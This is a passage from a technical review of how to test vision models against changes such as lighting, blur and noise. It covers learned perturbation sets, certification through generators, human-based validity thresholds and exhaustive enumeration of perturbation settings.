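The training data are pairs of photographs, x and x̃, where x̃ shows the scene in x under a different condition. Nobody has to describe the condition or measure it. Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks that train together:

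- The encoder receives both photographs and outputs a range of plausible codes for the change between them, as a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code.
- The prior network receives only x and outputs the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of the codes to expect for that scene.
- The decoder is the generator itself, g. It receives x and a code z and outputs the picture g(z, x).

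At each step, the program draws a code from the encoder's range, lets the decoder produce a picture from it, and adjusts all three networks to reduce

loss = difference between g(z, x) and x̃ + β × KL(encoder's range, prior's range).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could put all of x̃ into the code and the decoder could copy it from there. The penalty grows as the code carries more information, so the code tends to hold only what x lacks, such as the new lighting.

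After training, the tester can generate new conditions from x alone. The learned perturbation set is every picture whose code lies within a radius R of the prior mean:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + u · σ(x), with ‖u‖ ≤ R }.

The vector u measures distance in standard deviations of the prior. To choose R, Wong and Kolter encode pairs held out of training, measure how far each code lies from the prior mean, and take the largest distance. Suppose the code is a single number and three such pairs land at −1.5, 0.3 and 2.1. The radius is then 2.1, and the set runs from −2.1 to 2.1. The method is attractive because this set includes conditions between the recorded ones. But the set also includes the stretch from −2.1 to −1.5, where there are no recordings. A code with hundreds of numbers has far more of these empty regions. Wong and Kolter accept this because, for a test against attackers, they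 consider a set that is too large better than one that is too small.

The radius is also harder to interpret than a severity level. In one experiment, a single generator was trained on 12 of the families from Hendrycks and Dietterich's suite, applied to the small photographs in the CIFAR10 collection. A radius of 5 included all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but left out fog, frost, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. Reducing the radius therefore removed whole families from the library instead of making each one milder.

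### Measuring the quality of a learned set

A formula defines its own set exactly, but a learned set may miss real changes or include impossible ones. Wong and Kolter ask that a learned set contain a close approximation of each real change (the "necessary subset" property) and that real changes have a reasonable probability when codes are drawn at random ("sufficient likelihood").

To measure the first property, they take a recorded pair and search for the code within the radius whose picture comes closest to x̃. The search starts from the encoder's code and takes 50 gradient steps. The remaining squared difference, averaged over pixels, is the approximation error. The search may miss the best code, so the true error is at most the measured one. To measure the second property, they draw five random codes within the radius and average the squared difference between each picture and x̃. This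 expected approximation error should be larger, because a varied set must contain many pictures unlike any particular x̃.

| Perturbations | Approximation error | Expected approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, scaling and shifts of handwritten digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 12 families from the fixed suite on small photographs | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Recorded lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The error of 0.006 is a squared quantity. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a typical difference of √0.006 ≈ 0.077 per pixel, or about 20 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. Averaging over pixels can also hide a local mistake. If the generator left out a shadow that darkens 1% of the picture by 0.7, this would add only 0.0049 to the error. A tester who cares about shadows should therefore check the regions and pairs with the largest errors as well as the mean.

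Wong and Kolter also prove that a CVAE with a low enough training loss has both properties. For containment, the proof gives a radius within which a good code must exist. In their lighting experiment, the code had 256 numbers and the average divergence on the test pairs was 65.8. For these values, and a ball that holds half of the probability, the theorem gives a radius of at least 24, but the experiment used 17. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the set contains real lighting changes, and the evidence for that is the measured error.

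Neither property limits how strange the other pictures in the set can be. Wong and Kolter point out that a function can be small on average and still have an arbitrarily high, narrow spike, so low training loss does not rule out a few codes that produce something very unlike a real change. A search for the worst case will tend to find those codes.

### The lighting experiment

The Multi-Illumination dataset contains 1,015 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting directions. A motor turned a fixed flash to a new direction for each photograph, according to *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026). No single lighting counts as the original, so Wong and Kolter trained their generator on random pairs of lightings from the same scene. They kept 30 scenes for the final test and used images of 125 × 187 pixels.

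The task was material segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as fabric, plastic, paper and so on. They compared four ways of training the model:

- on photographs with one fixed, neutral lighting angle
- on the recorded photographs with all lightings
- on pictures that the generator produced from random codes
- on pictures that the generator produced from the most harmful codes a gradient search could find (adversarial training)

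They then measured the share of correctly labelled pixels in the test scenes, first on the recorded photographs and then under generated lighting chosen to lower that share the most within a given radius. A radius of 7.35 covered half of the held-out codes, 8.81 covered three quarters and 17 covered all of them.

| Training | Recorded lighting | Worst found, radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
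|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting angle | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| All recorded lightings | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random generated lightings | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial training | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

The headline result, in the last column, is the rise from 27.1% with training on the recorded photographs to 35.4% with adversarial training. Both figures are for lighting made by the same generator that supplied the adversarial training pictures. On real photographs of the test scenes, training on the recorded lightings does better, at 45.2% against 41.7% for adversarial training.

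The gain also depends heavily on the radius, falling from 8.3 percentage points at 17 to 2.3 at 8.81 and 1.4 at 7.35. The largest radius comes from the most extreme held-out code, and Wong and Kolter report that at this radius the search begins to produce images with dark shadows that obscure the objects. Some of these images may no longer be valid inputs. An engineer who expects ordinary changes in indoor lighting has good reason to prefer the model trained on recordings. Adversarial training suits an engineer who needs protection against the worst generated lighting and can accept lower everyday accuracy.

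### Proofs that run through the generator

Because a search can miss the worst lighting, a tester may also want a guarantee for every code within a radius. Wong and Kolter use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the code many times, lets the model label each resulting picture and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy codes leads to that answer, the answer cannot change within a radius of

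s × Φ⁻¹(p),

where s is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With the s of 6.90 that they chose for lighting, a guarantee at radius 7.35 requires about 86% of the noisy codes to agree. They obtained one, with the correct label, for 12.4% of pixels. The model's accuracy on recorded lighting was 30.7%, well below that of the models in the table. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not a single run of the model, and because p is an estimate from samples, it carries a small chance of error. Researchers still use this approach: *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies it to the codes of a generator in order to test classifiers that reason through named concepts.

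*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) replaces the estimate with a proof. The method connects the generator's output to the classifier's input, which makes one larger network whose input is the code. Proving that the classifier answers correctly on every picture in the set then means proving that the combined network answers correctly for every code up to a given size, which existing verification programs can attempt. The work also forms a chapter of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

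The difficulty lies in the generator's last layer, which usually applies an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, to every pixel. Verification programs handle straight lines much better than curves. Wu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They enclose each curve between two straight lines. The enclosed region contains every output that the real network can produce, plus some that it can't.
2. The verification program looks for a wrong answer within this region. If there is none, the property holds for the real network too.
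3. If the program finds a wrong answer, they check it against the real curves. A match is a genuine counterexample.
4. If it relies on an impossible output, they add a bound made of two line segments that excludes it, and return to step 2.

This refinement helped moderately. For shear, which slants a handwritten digit sideways, the average size that they could prove for one pair of networks rose from 0.139 to 0.157. They then took the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly for each family, and counted how many they could certify within 20 minutes each:

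| Family | Size 0.1 | Size 0.2 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits: scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Small colour photographs: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image may go uncertified because it has a genuine counterexample or because the program ran out of time, so the fall from 76 to 4 for shear does not mean that the classifier fails on the 96 uncertified images at size 0.2.

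The sizes are in standard deviations of the prior, not degrees of slant, and Wu and colleagues note that these differ between images and between generators. The table therefore can't show that the classifier tolerates brightness better than rotation. The sizes are also all small. The code has eight numbers, and even if each may vary independently by up to 0.5, the permitted region holds less than 0.05% of the prior's probability. Some of the eight may barely affect the picture, but even if only one mattered, size 0.1 would include just 8% of the codes and size 0.5 about 38%. The region is centred on the generator's typical output, so it may not contain the original image. For example, Wu and colleagues trained the digit generator for shear on strengths from 0.2 to 1.0, which leaves out the unslanted digit.

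A proof can nevertheless reveal differences that an accuracy score misses. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on generated shear. Two had similar accuracy, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at size 0.1 the proofs succeeded for 37.0% of images with one and 73.8% with the other. A classifier trained on generated shear did best, at 86.6%.

These experiments are small in scale. The digit classifier has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and Wu and colleagues say their method can't yet handle popular larger architectures. Despite the paper's title, the training pairs came from formulas, not recordings. For a family such as shear, a tester can verify the model against the formula directly and avoid the generator's errors. Verifying through a generator is more useful for changes without a formula, such as recorded lighting, but Wu and colleagues did not test those.

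### Real changes outside the generated set

A proof over generated pictures covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce a certain real shadow, the model may fail on that shadow even though the proof is correct. If the generator produces impossible pictures, the model may fail the test for reasons that would never matter in use. Leaving out real changes is the more dangerous error because the tester gets no warning.

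If the nearest generated picture differs from a real one by the typical 0.077 per pixel calculated above, that is still far more than the 0.007 needed for Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known pixel attack. The generator's errors are much less likely to fool the model because they are not designed to, but that is not enough for a proof. To extend the guarantee to the real picture, the tester would also have to prove that the model withstands every change up to the size of the difference between the two pictures.

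Wong and Kolter checked their set on scenes that the generator had never seen, which is good evidence that it works in new rooms. But the lighting in those rooms came from the same 25 flash directions, so the test gives little evidence about sunlight through a window, coloured lamps or several lights at once. In the CIFAR10 experiment, they also tested classifiers on three additional families of image change, and adversarial training with the generator scored 89.9%, against 85.0% for training directly on the perturbed pictures. This shows that the classifier generalised to new changes, but not that the learned set contained them. A more direct check would be to train the generator on 20 of the flash directions and measure its approximation error on the other five.

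Wu and colleagues rely partly on inspection. When the proof fails, a person can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. They also suggest involving people in validating the generated changes. Inspection can catch bad pictures in the set, but it can't find pictures that are missing because the generator never makes them. The remedy is to collect more recordings, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be costly, for example when it means photographing the same street at different times of day.

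### Diffusion models and rendered scenes

Large text-to-image models offer a way around the cost of recording. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. For each kind of object and each change, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model's weights that makes a phrase such as "in heavy snow" take more or less effect. The adapted weights are

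θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where θ now stands for the model's original weights. The tester raises s to get more snow. Switching the adapter off during the early steps, which set the layout, keeps the object roughly in place. The benchmark covers 14 changes, six of them weather and eight of them styles such as cartoon or sculpture, at five severity levels for 100 kinds of object.

Applying the changes at several levels of severity revealed differences between models that a single level would have missed. With the painting style, a vision transformer did better than the other models at low severity but worse at high severity.

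These changes come from what the diffusion model learned to associate with words such as "heavy snow", not from recorded pairs of photographs, and Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that other features may change along with the snow. They compared their generated weather with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs with weather labels. A classifier trained on OOD-CV stayed at about 95% accuracy on the generated pictures up to a scale of 1.5. Its accuracy began to decline at 2.0, but it remained higher than on the real photographs at every scale tested, up to 3.0. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, such as noise and poor image quality. Generated weather may also be easier to handle than real weather. Until a test separates these two explanations, a good score on generated snow is weak evidence that a model is safe in real snow.

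Newer image models have not solved the problem for lighting. Giroux and colleagues tested 16 generative models from the past four years on the Multi-Illumination photographs. They had each model insert a matte grey sphere into a scene, estimated the direction of the light from the sphere's shading, and compared it with the direction estimated from a real sphere photographed in the same place. Accuracy had not improved over time. The models tended to light the sphere from the front, and their errors grew as the true light moved to the side or above. Inserting an object is a different task from relighting a whole scene, but a tester who builds a lighting library with such a model should check whether the library lacks side lighting.

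Rendering gives the tester more control, because the parameters describe the scene itself. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian splat scenes, which represent a place as many soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions. Its method calculates bounds on every image that a camera could produce within a continuous range of positions, and a verification program can then check a vision model against all of those images. The bounding method runs 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier method of this kind, which used scenes built from meshes. A range of camera positions in metres is much easier to judge than a radius in a 256-number code. The guarantee still depends on how accurately the blobs reproduce the real place, and it covers only places that someone has modelled.

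## Deciding which perturbed inputs are fair tests

Formulas, generators and rendered scenes can all produce inputs that no model should have to handle, so the tester has to decide how strongly each method may alter an input. A perturbed input is valid if its correct answer is unchanged and the condition it represents occurs in use. These two requirements need different evidence. People can determine whether a road sign is still readable by looking at the altered pictures, while weather records, camera data sheets and driving logs show how dark the road gets.

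| | Occurs in use | Does not occur in use |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read the sign** | A photograph taken at dusk | The same photograph with its red and green channels swapped |
| **People cannot read the sign** | Fog thick enough to hide the sign | A daylight photograph multiplied by zero |

Of these four, only the photograph at dusk is a fair test of reading signs. The thick fog is worth testing separately, because cars do drive in it and a model might confidently report a speed limit when the right answer is that no sign is readable.

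### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

Suppose that people can read signs in photographs darkened to a gain of 0.1, the darkest road in the area of use corresponds to a gain of 0.2, and a model starts to fail below 0.3. A library that goes down to 0.2 will reveal the real failures between 0.2 and 0.3. If the tester extends it to 0.05, the report will also include false failures on pictures darker than any the car will encounter. If the tester stops at 0.5, the model will pass at every setting, but only because the library leaves out the range where the model fails.

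A single impossible condition lowers worst-case robustness more than average robustness. Suppose a model classifies 95% of pictures correctly at each of four perturbation levels and none at a fifth, which turns every picture black. Including the fifth level lowers average robustness from 95% to 76% and worst-case robustness from 95% to zero. Very mild conditions inflate the average by adding easy successes.

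### Measuring change as people see it

A fixed parameter range rarely suits every picture. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that brightening a bright picture makes objects harder to see, while brightening a dark one makes them easier to see. The researchers, a group around Marsha Chechik at the University of Toronto, therefore limit how much the picture visibly changes instead of limiting the parameter.

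An earlier position paper by Hu, Salay and colleagues, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed that a vision model should tolerate any change that does not alter human perception. They added increasing amounts of noise to one street photograph and used a formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), to calculate that the noise became visible at a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed before.

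That limit looks far too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means a standard deviation of 0.26, or about 66 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image, which most people would notice at once. A variance of 0.001 corresponds to about 8 steps. The detector still made a mistake, but a formula for visibility clearly needs checking against real people.

In the 2022 paper, the group measured visual change, Δv, with a second formula, visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original picture's visual information remains in the altered one:

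Δv = 1 − VIF,

with Δv set to 0 if VSNR finds no visible change or if VIF exceeds 1, meaning that the change improved the picture. A poster for the paper by Hu, Marsso and colleagues illustrates the scale with artificial frost. At 0.005 the picture has hardly changed, at 0.71 the change is still reasonable, and at 0.96 people can't recognise the object. The measure works for noise, blur, brightness, contrast and colour, but not for rotations or shifts.

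To choose the perturbation families, Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, and kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that apply to single images. Of 50 image changes in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could also vary continuously. They tested eight. The checklist is evidence that a kind of change can matter in real use, but it doesn't show how strong the change gets.

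### Thresholds from people's performance

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight families, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures and five judged each original, for 80,000 answers in total. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

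Hu and colleagues then sorted the altered pictures by Δv, smoothed the results and looked for the first interval in which people did significantly worse than on the originals. They did this once for giving the correct answer and once for giving the same answer as on the original, and repeated the experiment for four families on the tiny, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10:

| Family | Ordinary photographs: correct answer | Ordinary photographs: same answer | CIFAR-10: correct answer | CIFAR-10: same answer |
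|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Shift of colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

The limits differ so widely between families that no single value of Δv works for all of them. They also differ between image collections: people tolerated JPEG compression up to 0.94 on ordinary photographs but only 0.60 on the tiny ones. Hu and colleagues state that the data apply to one task, one kind of image and one family. Within that scope the limits seem stable, since random subsets of 60% of the pictures gave similar curves. Some values remain uncertain. For brightness, the paper's worked example uses 0.80 and 0.86 instead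 of the 0.87 in its table.

The limits also depend on the design of the experiment. Drivers can look at a sign for longer than 200 milliseconds, so showing the images for longer might give wider limits. Reading the number on a speed sign is much harder than deciding whether an image shows a car, so the limits for that task would probably be narrower. Small studies tend to give limits that are too wide because they can miss a real decline in accuracy. If people are right on 95% of the originals, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a decline only if accuracy falls to about 91% with 100 answers per interval, or to about 94% with 1,000.

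Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,718 people on 14 families, with 16 categories to choose from, in a larger experiment reported in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. Their accuracy fell slowly as Δv rose, then quickly after a turning point. People responded similarly across four kinds of noise and across five kinds of blur, so a tester can reuse one human limit within each group. Checking whether people can tell two families apart takes about 5 minutes, compared with 5.5 hours for the full experiment. The models still need a separate test on each family, because most handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise.

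Inputs can still contain usable information beyond the human limit. Under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. It is better to use the limit to mark the range in which one can reasonably demand a correct answer.

### Keeping the correct answer or the previous one

Hu and colleagues turn the two kinds of threshold into two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on pictures altered by no more than the limit as it is on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model to keep its previous answer as often across the whole range of changes as it does for the mildest ones. The second requirement needs no correct labels, so a tester can check it on unlabelled pictures from the place where the model is used.

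A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other. In one small example, ResNet-50 was right on one of three original images and two of six brightness-altered versions. Its accuracy stayed at one third, so it met the requirement for correctness. But it failed the requirement for prediction because it kept its previous answer on only five of the six, compared with all three of the mildest versions.

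The difference also showed up in rankings. On JPEG compression in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's suite, the most accurate of seven models ranked fifth at preserving correctness and first at preserving predictions. A related model ranked second both by accuracy and at preserving correctness, but last at preserving predictions.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, but the criterion was very strict. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points under noise, and the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.61. With that much uncertainty, the model could pass only by scoring 1.0 point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones (1.645 × 0.61). It was already right on 99.5% of the clean ones, so it would have needed more than 100% on the noisy ones. Other declines were unmistakable, such as one model's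 fall from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes on the small pictures.

Both requirements apply to averages over the permitted range, so good results on mild changes can offset poor ones near the limit. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model is robust in the worst case.

### Limits in a published suite

Hu and colleagues compared the fixed severity levels of ImageNet-C with the human thresholds. They found that its brightness changes go beyond the range people tolerate, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost don't cover that range. A model can therefore be wrongly failed for brightness changes that people don't tolerate either, or pass the noise, blur and frost tests without being tested on the full range that people do.

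Shen and colleagues measured the gaps by dividing the scale of Δv from 0 to 1 into 40 equal intervals and counting an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures. By this measure, ImageNet-C covered 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. Drawing the parameters at random from a continuous range raised these figures to 100%, 87% and 97%. For shot noise, random drawing covered only 59% of the scale, because the noise grows exponentially with the parameter and few draws produce a mild change.

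Such gaps can change which model looks better. ImageNet-C has almost no pictures with Gaussian noise below a Δv of 0.5, and one network did better than a variant of itself on that suite but worse over the whole scale. Shen and colleagues average up to a Δv of 1, where none of the original is visible, because they want to compare models with people. An acceptance test shouldn't aim to cover the whole scale. A tester who wants only valid inputs should stop at the human limit, or earlier if the operating conditions are milder.

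### Quality scores as a substitute for people

Experiments with people are expensive, especially for combinations of perturbations. Arif and colleagues leave the choice of valid conditions to experts in the application, but they also examine whether an automatic score can help. For pictures they use the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which measures how far apart the sets of original and altered pictures are in the internal features of an image-recognition network. A low score means the altered pictures, as a group, still resemble the originals. For text they use BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the original and edited sentences.

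Based on example driving pictures, KID scores up to roughly 0.06 were judged to be generally valid. One picture with four perturbations, at severity levels 1, 1, 3 and 5, looked plausible and came from a condition with a KID of 0.043. Another version, with three perturbations whose levels also added up to 10, looked implausible and had a KID of 0.088. Some combinations had low scores even when their levels added up to 14 out of a possible 20. Adding up severity levels is therefore a poor way to decide which combinations to exclude.

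A KID score isn't enough to show that a perturbed picture is a fair test either. Arif and colleagues show pictures with equal scores, only some of which are recognisable, and some pictures with higher (worse) scores that are easier to recognise than pictures with lower ones. This is unsurprising, since KID compares whole collections of pictures and doesn't measure whether a particular sign is readable. Realistic pictures can also get a bad score if they look very different from the originals, as a snowstorm would if the original photographs all showed sunny streets.

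They also tried to predict the scores of larger combinations from those of single changes and pairs, the same way they predict accuracy. The average error was close to zero on three of their five benchmarks but about 0.1 on the other two, which is too large for a cut-off near 0.06. The safest use of such a score is probably to choose which conditions a person should look at first.

A quality score also can't show whether a condition occurs in real use. The strongest scale setting in the driving benchmark enlarges the image sixfold, and whether that is realistic depends on the camera. Arif and colleagues suggest using a camera's focal range to limit zoom.

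### Checking edited text and duplicate inputs

For the text half of their library, Wan and Wang restricted the edits themselves. Their program never changes question words, negations, quantities, directions, words containing digits or words of fewer than four letters. Typing errors affect only the inside of a word. Errors imitating bad text recognition keep the first letter, so at the strongest level "been" becomes "b33n".

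Two annotators then judged 300 edited questions, five for each combination of text family, level and source. They agreed that all 300 kept their meaning and remained readable. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 98.7%, so up to about 1.3% of the edited questions could still be faulty. Each family had only 15 questions at each level, so the lower bound for any one of these settings is about 80%. The annotators judged only the text, so their agreement doesn't show that people could answer every edited question about a blurred picture.

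A perturbation can also leave the input unchanged. Wan and Wang's library nominally has 661,500 inputs per model (1,500 questions under 441 conditions each), but when they compared the pixels and text, only 384,069 were distinct. Many edits are applied at random and often leave short questions unchanged. At the lowest level, each eligible word has an 8% chance of a typing error, so a question with five such words stays intact 66% of the time (0.92 to the power 5). Each intact question is then paired with the original picture and its 20 altered versions, which produces 21 duplicates of inputs already in the library.

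Duplicates inflate the apparent coverage, and they make a condition look easier than it is because some of its inputs are unaltered. However, they can be used to check repeatability without extra runs. Among 37,842 groups of identical inputs, each of the four models gave inconsistent answers in 117 to 2,997 groups, even though the settings allowed no deliberate randomness.

Severity levels need checking as well. In this library the program sets the direction of each brightness change separately, so level 3 may brighten a picture that level 4 darkens. A model that passes level 4 has not necessarily passed a stronger version of level 3.

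### Operating ranges in standards

International standards treat the range of inputs as part of a robustness claim. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its table of contents places the "notion of domain" before properties such as stability and sensitivity. According to a summary of the standard, the user defines the input domain through attributes and bounding conditions, which correspond roughly to a library's parameters and their ranges. A draft third part adds statistical methods, which can explore varied conditions more widely when exhaustive testing is too hard.

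Guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the conditions of use. It distinguishes the operational domain, which applies to the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions in which the machine-learned part has to work. EASA has also proposed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation on them and a second proposal planned for 2026.

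It is still mostly up to the developer to turn such a statement into numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on how to get from assumptions about the system to requirements for its neural networks.

Suppose an operator states that a landing camera must work in light from 20,000 down to 200 lux, a factor of 100. If the camera can lengthen its exposure 25-fold, its darkest pictures will have a quarter of the normal signal, so the gain should run from 1 down to 0.25 rather than 0.01. For pixel values stored with the usual gamma encoding, the lower limit is about 0.53 (0.25 to the power 1/2.2). The longer exposure also produces up to 25 times as much motion blur, so the stated light range sets the limit for the blur family too.

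### What to record for each family

The tester should fix the limits before running the model, because anyone who knows where it fails can shrink the range until it passes. For the landing camera's darkening family, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Formula, pixel scale and order of operations | Gain on linear pixel values, then sensor noise, then encoding |
| Range, with a physical unit | Gain from 1 to 0.25, for light from 20,000 to 200 lux |
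| Evidence that the range occurs in use | The operator's stated conditions and the camera's exposure settings |
| Evidence that the correct answer survives | Number of people, viewing time, task and accuracy at each level |
| Treatment of unreadable inputs | A separate set in which "runway not visible" is the correct answer |
| Levels, directions and random seeds | Five levels, all darker than the original, with three noise seeds each |
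| Inputs that the test really contains | Nominal and distinct counts, and the share of clipped pixels |
| Exclusions | Number of inputs removed, the reason, and whether the tester had already seen the model's results |

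## Checking every setting of one perturbation

Testers often run a model at only five levels within a chosen range, such as gains from 1 to 0.25 for the landing camera. The model may pass at all five and still fail between them. With a single perturbation family, the tester can often check the whole range. If the range produces a finite number of different images, the tester can run the model on all of them. Otherwise, a verification program may prove that no setting in the range changes the answer.

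### Listing every different image

An ordinary greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Adding 1.2 to every pixel gives the same image as adding 1, because the program rounds the results. Only whole-number shifts produce new images, and a shift of 255 up or down already turns the image entirely white or black. So there are at most 511 brightness shifts to test, from −255 to 255.

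A gain can take any value, but rounding limits its effects too. Suppose that an image has two pixels, with values of 150 and 200, and the gain runs from 1 to 1.005:

| Gain | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.0025 | 150 | 200 |
| 1.0025 to 1.0033 | 150 | 201 |
| 1.0033 to 1.005 | 151 | 201 |

The infinitely many gains in the range produce only three different images, so three runs of the model cover the whole range. In general, a pixel with original value x switches from k to k + 1 when the gain passes (k + 0.5) / x. An image has at most 255 different non-zero pixel values, each with at most 255 switching points, so changing the gain can produce at most about 65,000 versions of the image.

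Checking every setting works only if the program rounds the image before the model receives it. Some test programs pass on unrounded decimals, which leaves no finite list of images to check. The list also covers only edited copies of a stored image, which can differ slightly from new photographs. A camera rounds after the light changes, so two pixels both stored as 150 may have started as 149.6 and 150.4, and they will reach the next grey level at different points as the light changes. A real photograph can therefore differ from the edited copy by one grey level at any pixel.

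### VeriVis and its critical values

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* extended this idea to twelve perturbation families with a tool called VeriVis. The paper uses the term "critical parameter values" for the settings that need testing. When these values are listed in increasing order, any setting between two neighbours gives the same image as one of them.

To find them, VeriVis separates each change into where a pixel moves and what value it takes. Both have a limited number of outcomes, because positions and pixel values are whole numbers. The tool computes a setting for each outcome, produces the image, runs the model and checks the answer. It needs no access to the model's internals, so a tester can reuse the same images for any model, including a commercial service.

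The number of images depends on the family. These are the counts for images of 224 × 224 pixels, with the time needed to test one photograph on VGG-19, an image classifier, using a laptop with one graphics card:

| Family | Range | Images to test | Growth with n pixels, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 3 directions | 3 | constant | 1.1 s |
| Average smoothing | windows 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | n | 1.4 s |
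| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | constant | 5 s |
| Shift | up to 10 pixels each way | 400 | n | 8.6 s |
| Contrast (a gain) | 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | constant | 225 s |
| Covering part of the image | every position | 33,856 | n | 238 s |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | n² | 715 s |
| Scale | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | n² | 1,799 s |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | n³ | 1,864 s |

The other three families are median smoothing, erosion and dilation, which need four images each.

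The number of distinct images to check grows with image size but remains manageable, as rotation shows. If an image becomes twice as wide and high, it has four times as many pixels, and each travels about twice as far during the same rotation. The pixels therefore cross about eight times as many grid lines, and each crossing can produce a new image. The published counts fit this estimate, rising from 8,370 for an image 100 pixels wide to 95,496 for one 224 pixels wide. By comparison, if every pixel of a greyscale image can take any of 256 values, the number of possible images is 256 to the power of the number of pixels, which is far too many to enumerate even for a tiny picture.

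Counting the settings can also reveal a mistake in a test. An image shifted by up to 10 pixels in each direction has 21 possible horizontal positions and 21 vertical ones, which makes 441 combinations, or 440 without the unshifted image. The paper lists 400, so the test may have missed part of the stated range.

The fifteen vision systems were six image classifiers, four models that steer cars, and five commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. All date from 2017 or earlier, so their scores are now of historical interest. With ten photographs per test, an average of 23 of the 200 brightness shifts changed the answer of MobileNet, a small classifier, compared with 43 for ResNet-50 and about 100 for Microsoft's service. A classifier failed whenever its top answer differed from its answer on the original photograph, so a model that repeated a wrong answer passed.

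For MobileNet, the researchers also counted how many of 100,000 test images passed at every setting of a family. The share ranged from 28.5% to 34.6% across median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, well below the model's ordinary accuracy of 70.7%. The paper's headline figure of 31.7% is the average of these four shares, so it doesn't cover lighting changes.

VeriVis also found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a gradient-based search. This figure counts failing settings, whereas a gradient search is designed to find just one failure per image. Counting the images on which each method found any failure would have been a fairer comparison.

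With average smoothing, one photograph failed at every window size above a threshold, but the brightness settings that caused failures followed no obvious pattern. A tester who checks only the two ends of a brightness range can therefore miss failures in the middle.

### Does the list miss any images?

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, criticise an unpublished framework whose description fits VeriVis. They call its method a heuristic search that is "necessarily incomplete", meaning that it cannot guarantee to find a failure if one exists. They had no access to the tool. The enumeration argument answers them for some families, but the published procedure has gaps in others:

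| Family | Does the list include every image? |
|---|---|
| Smoothing, erosion, dilation, reflection, covering | Yes, because the settings are whole numbers or a few directions |
| Brightness | Yes, if the program rounds the image |
| Shift | Yes for whole pixels, no for fractions of a pixel |
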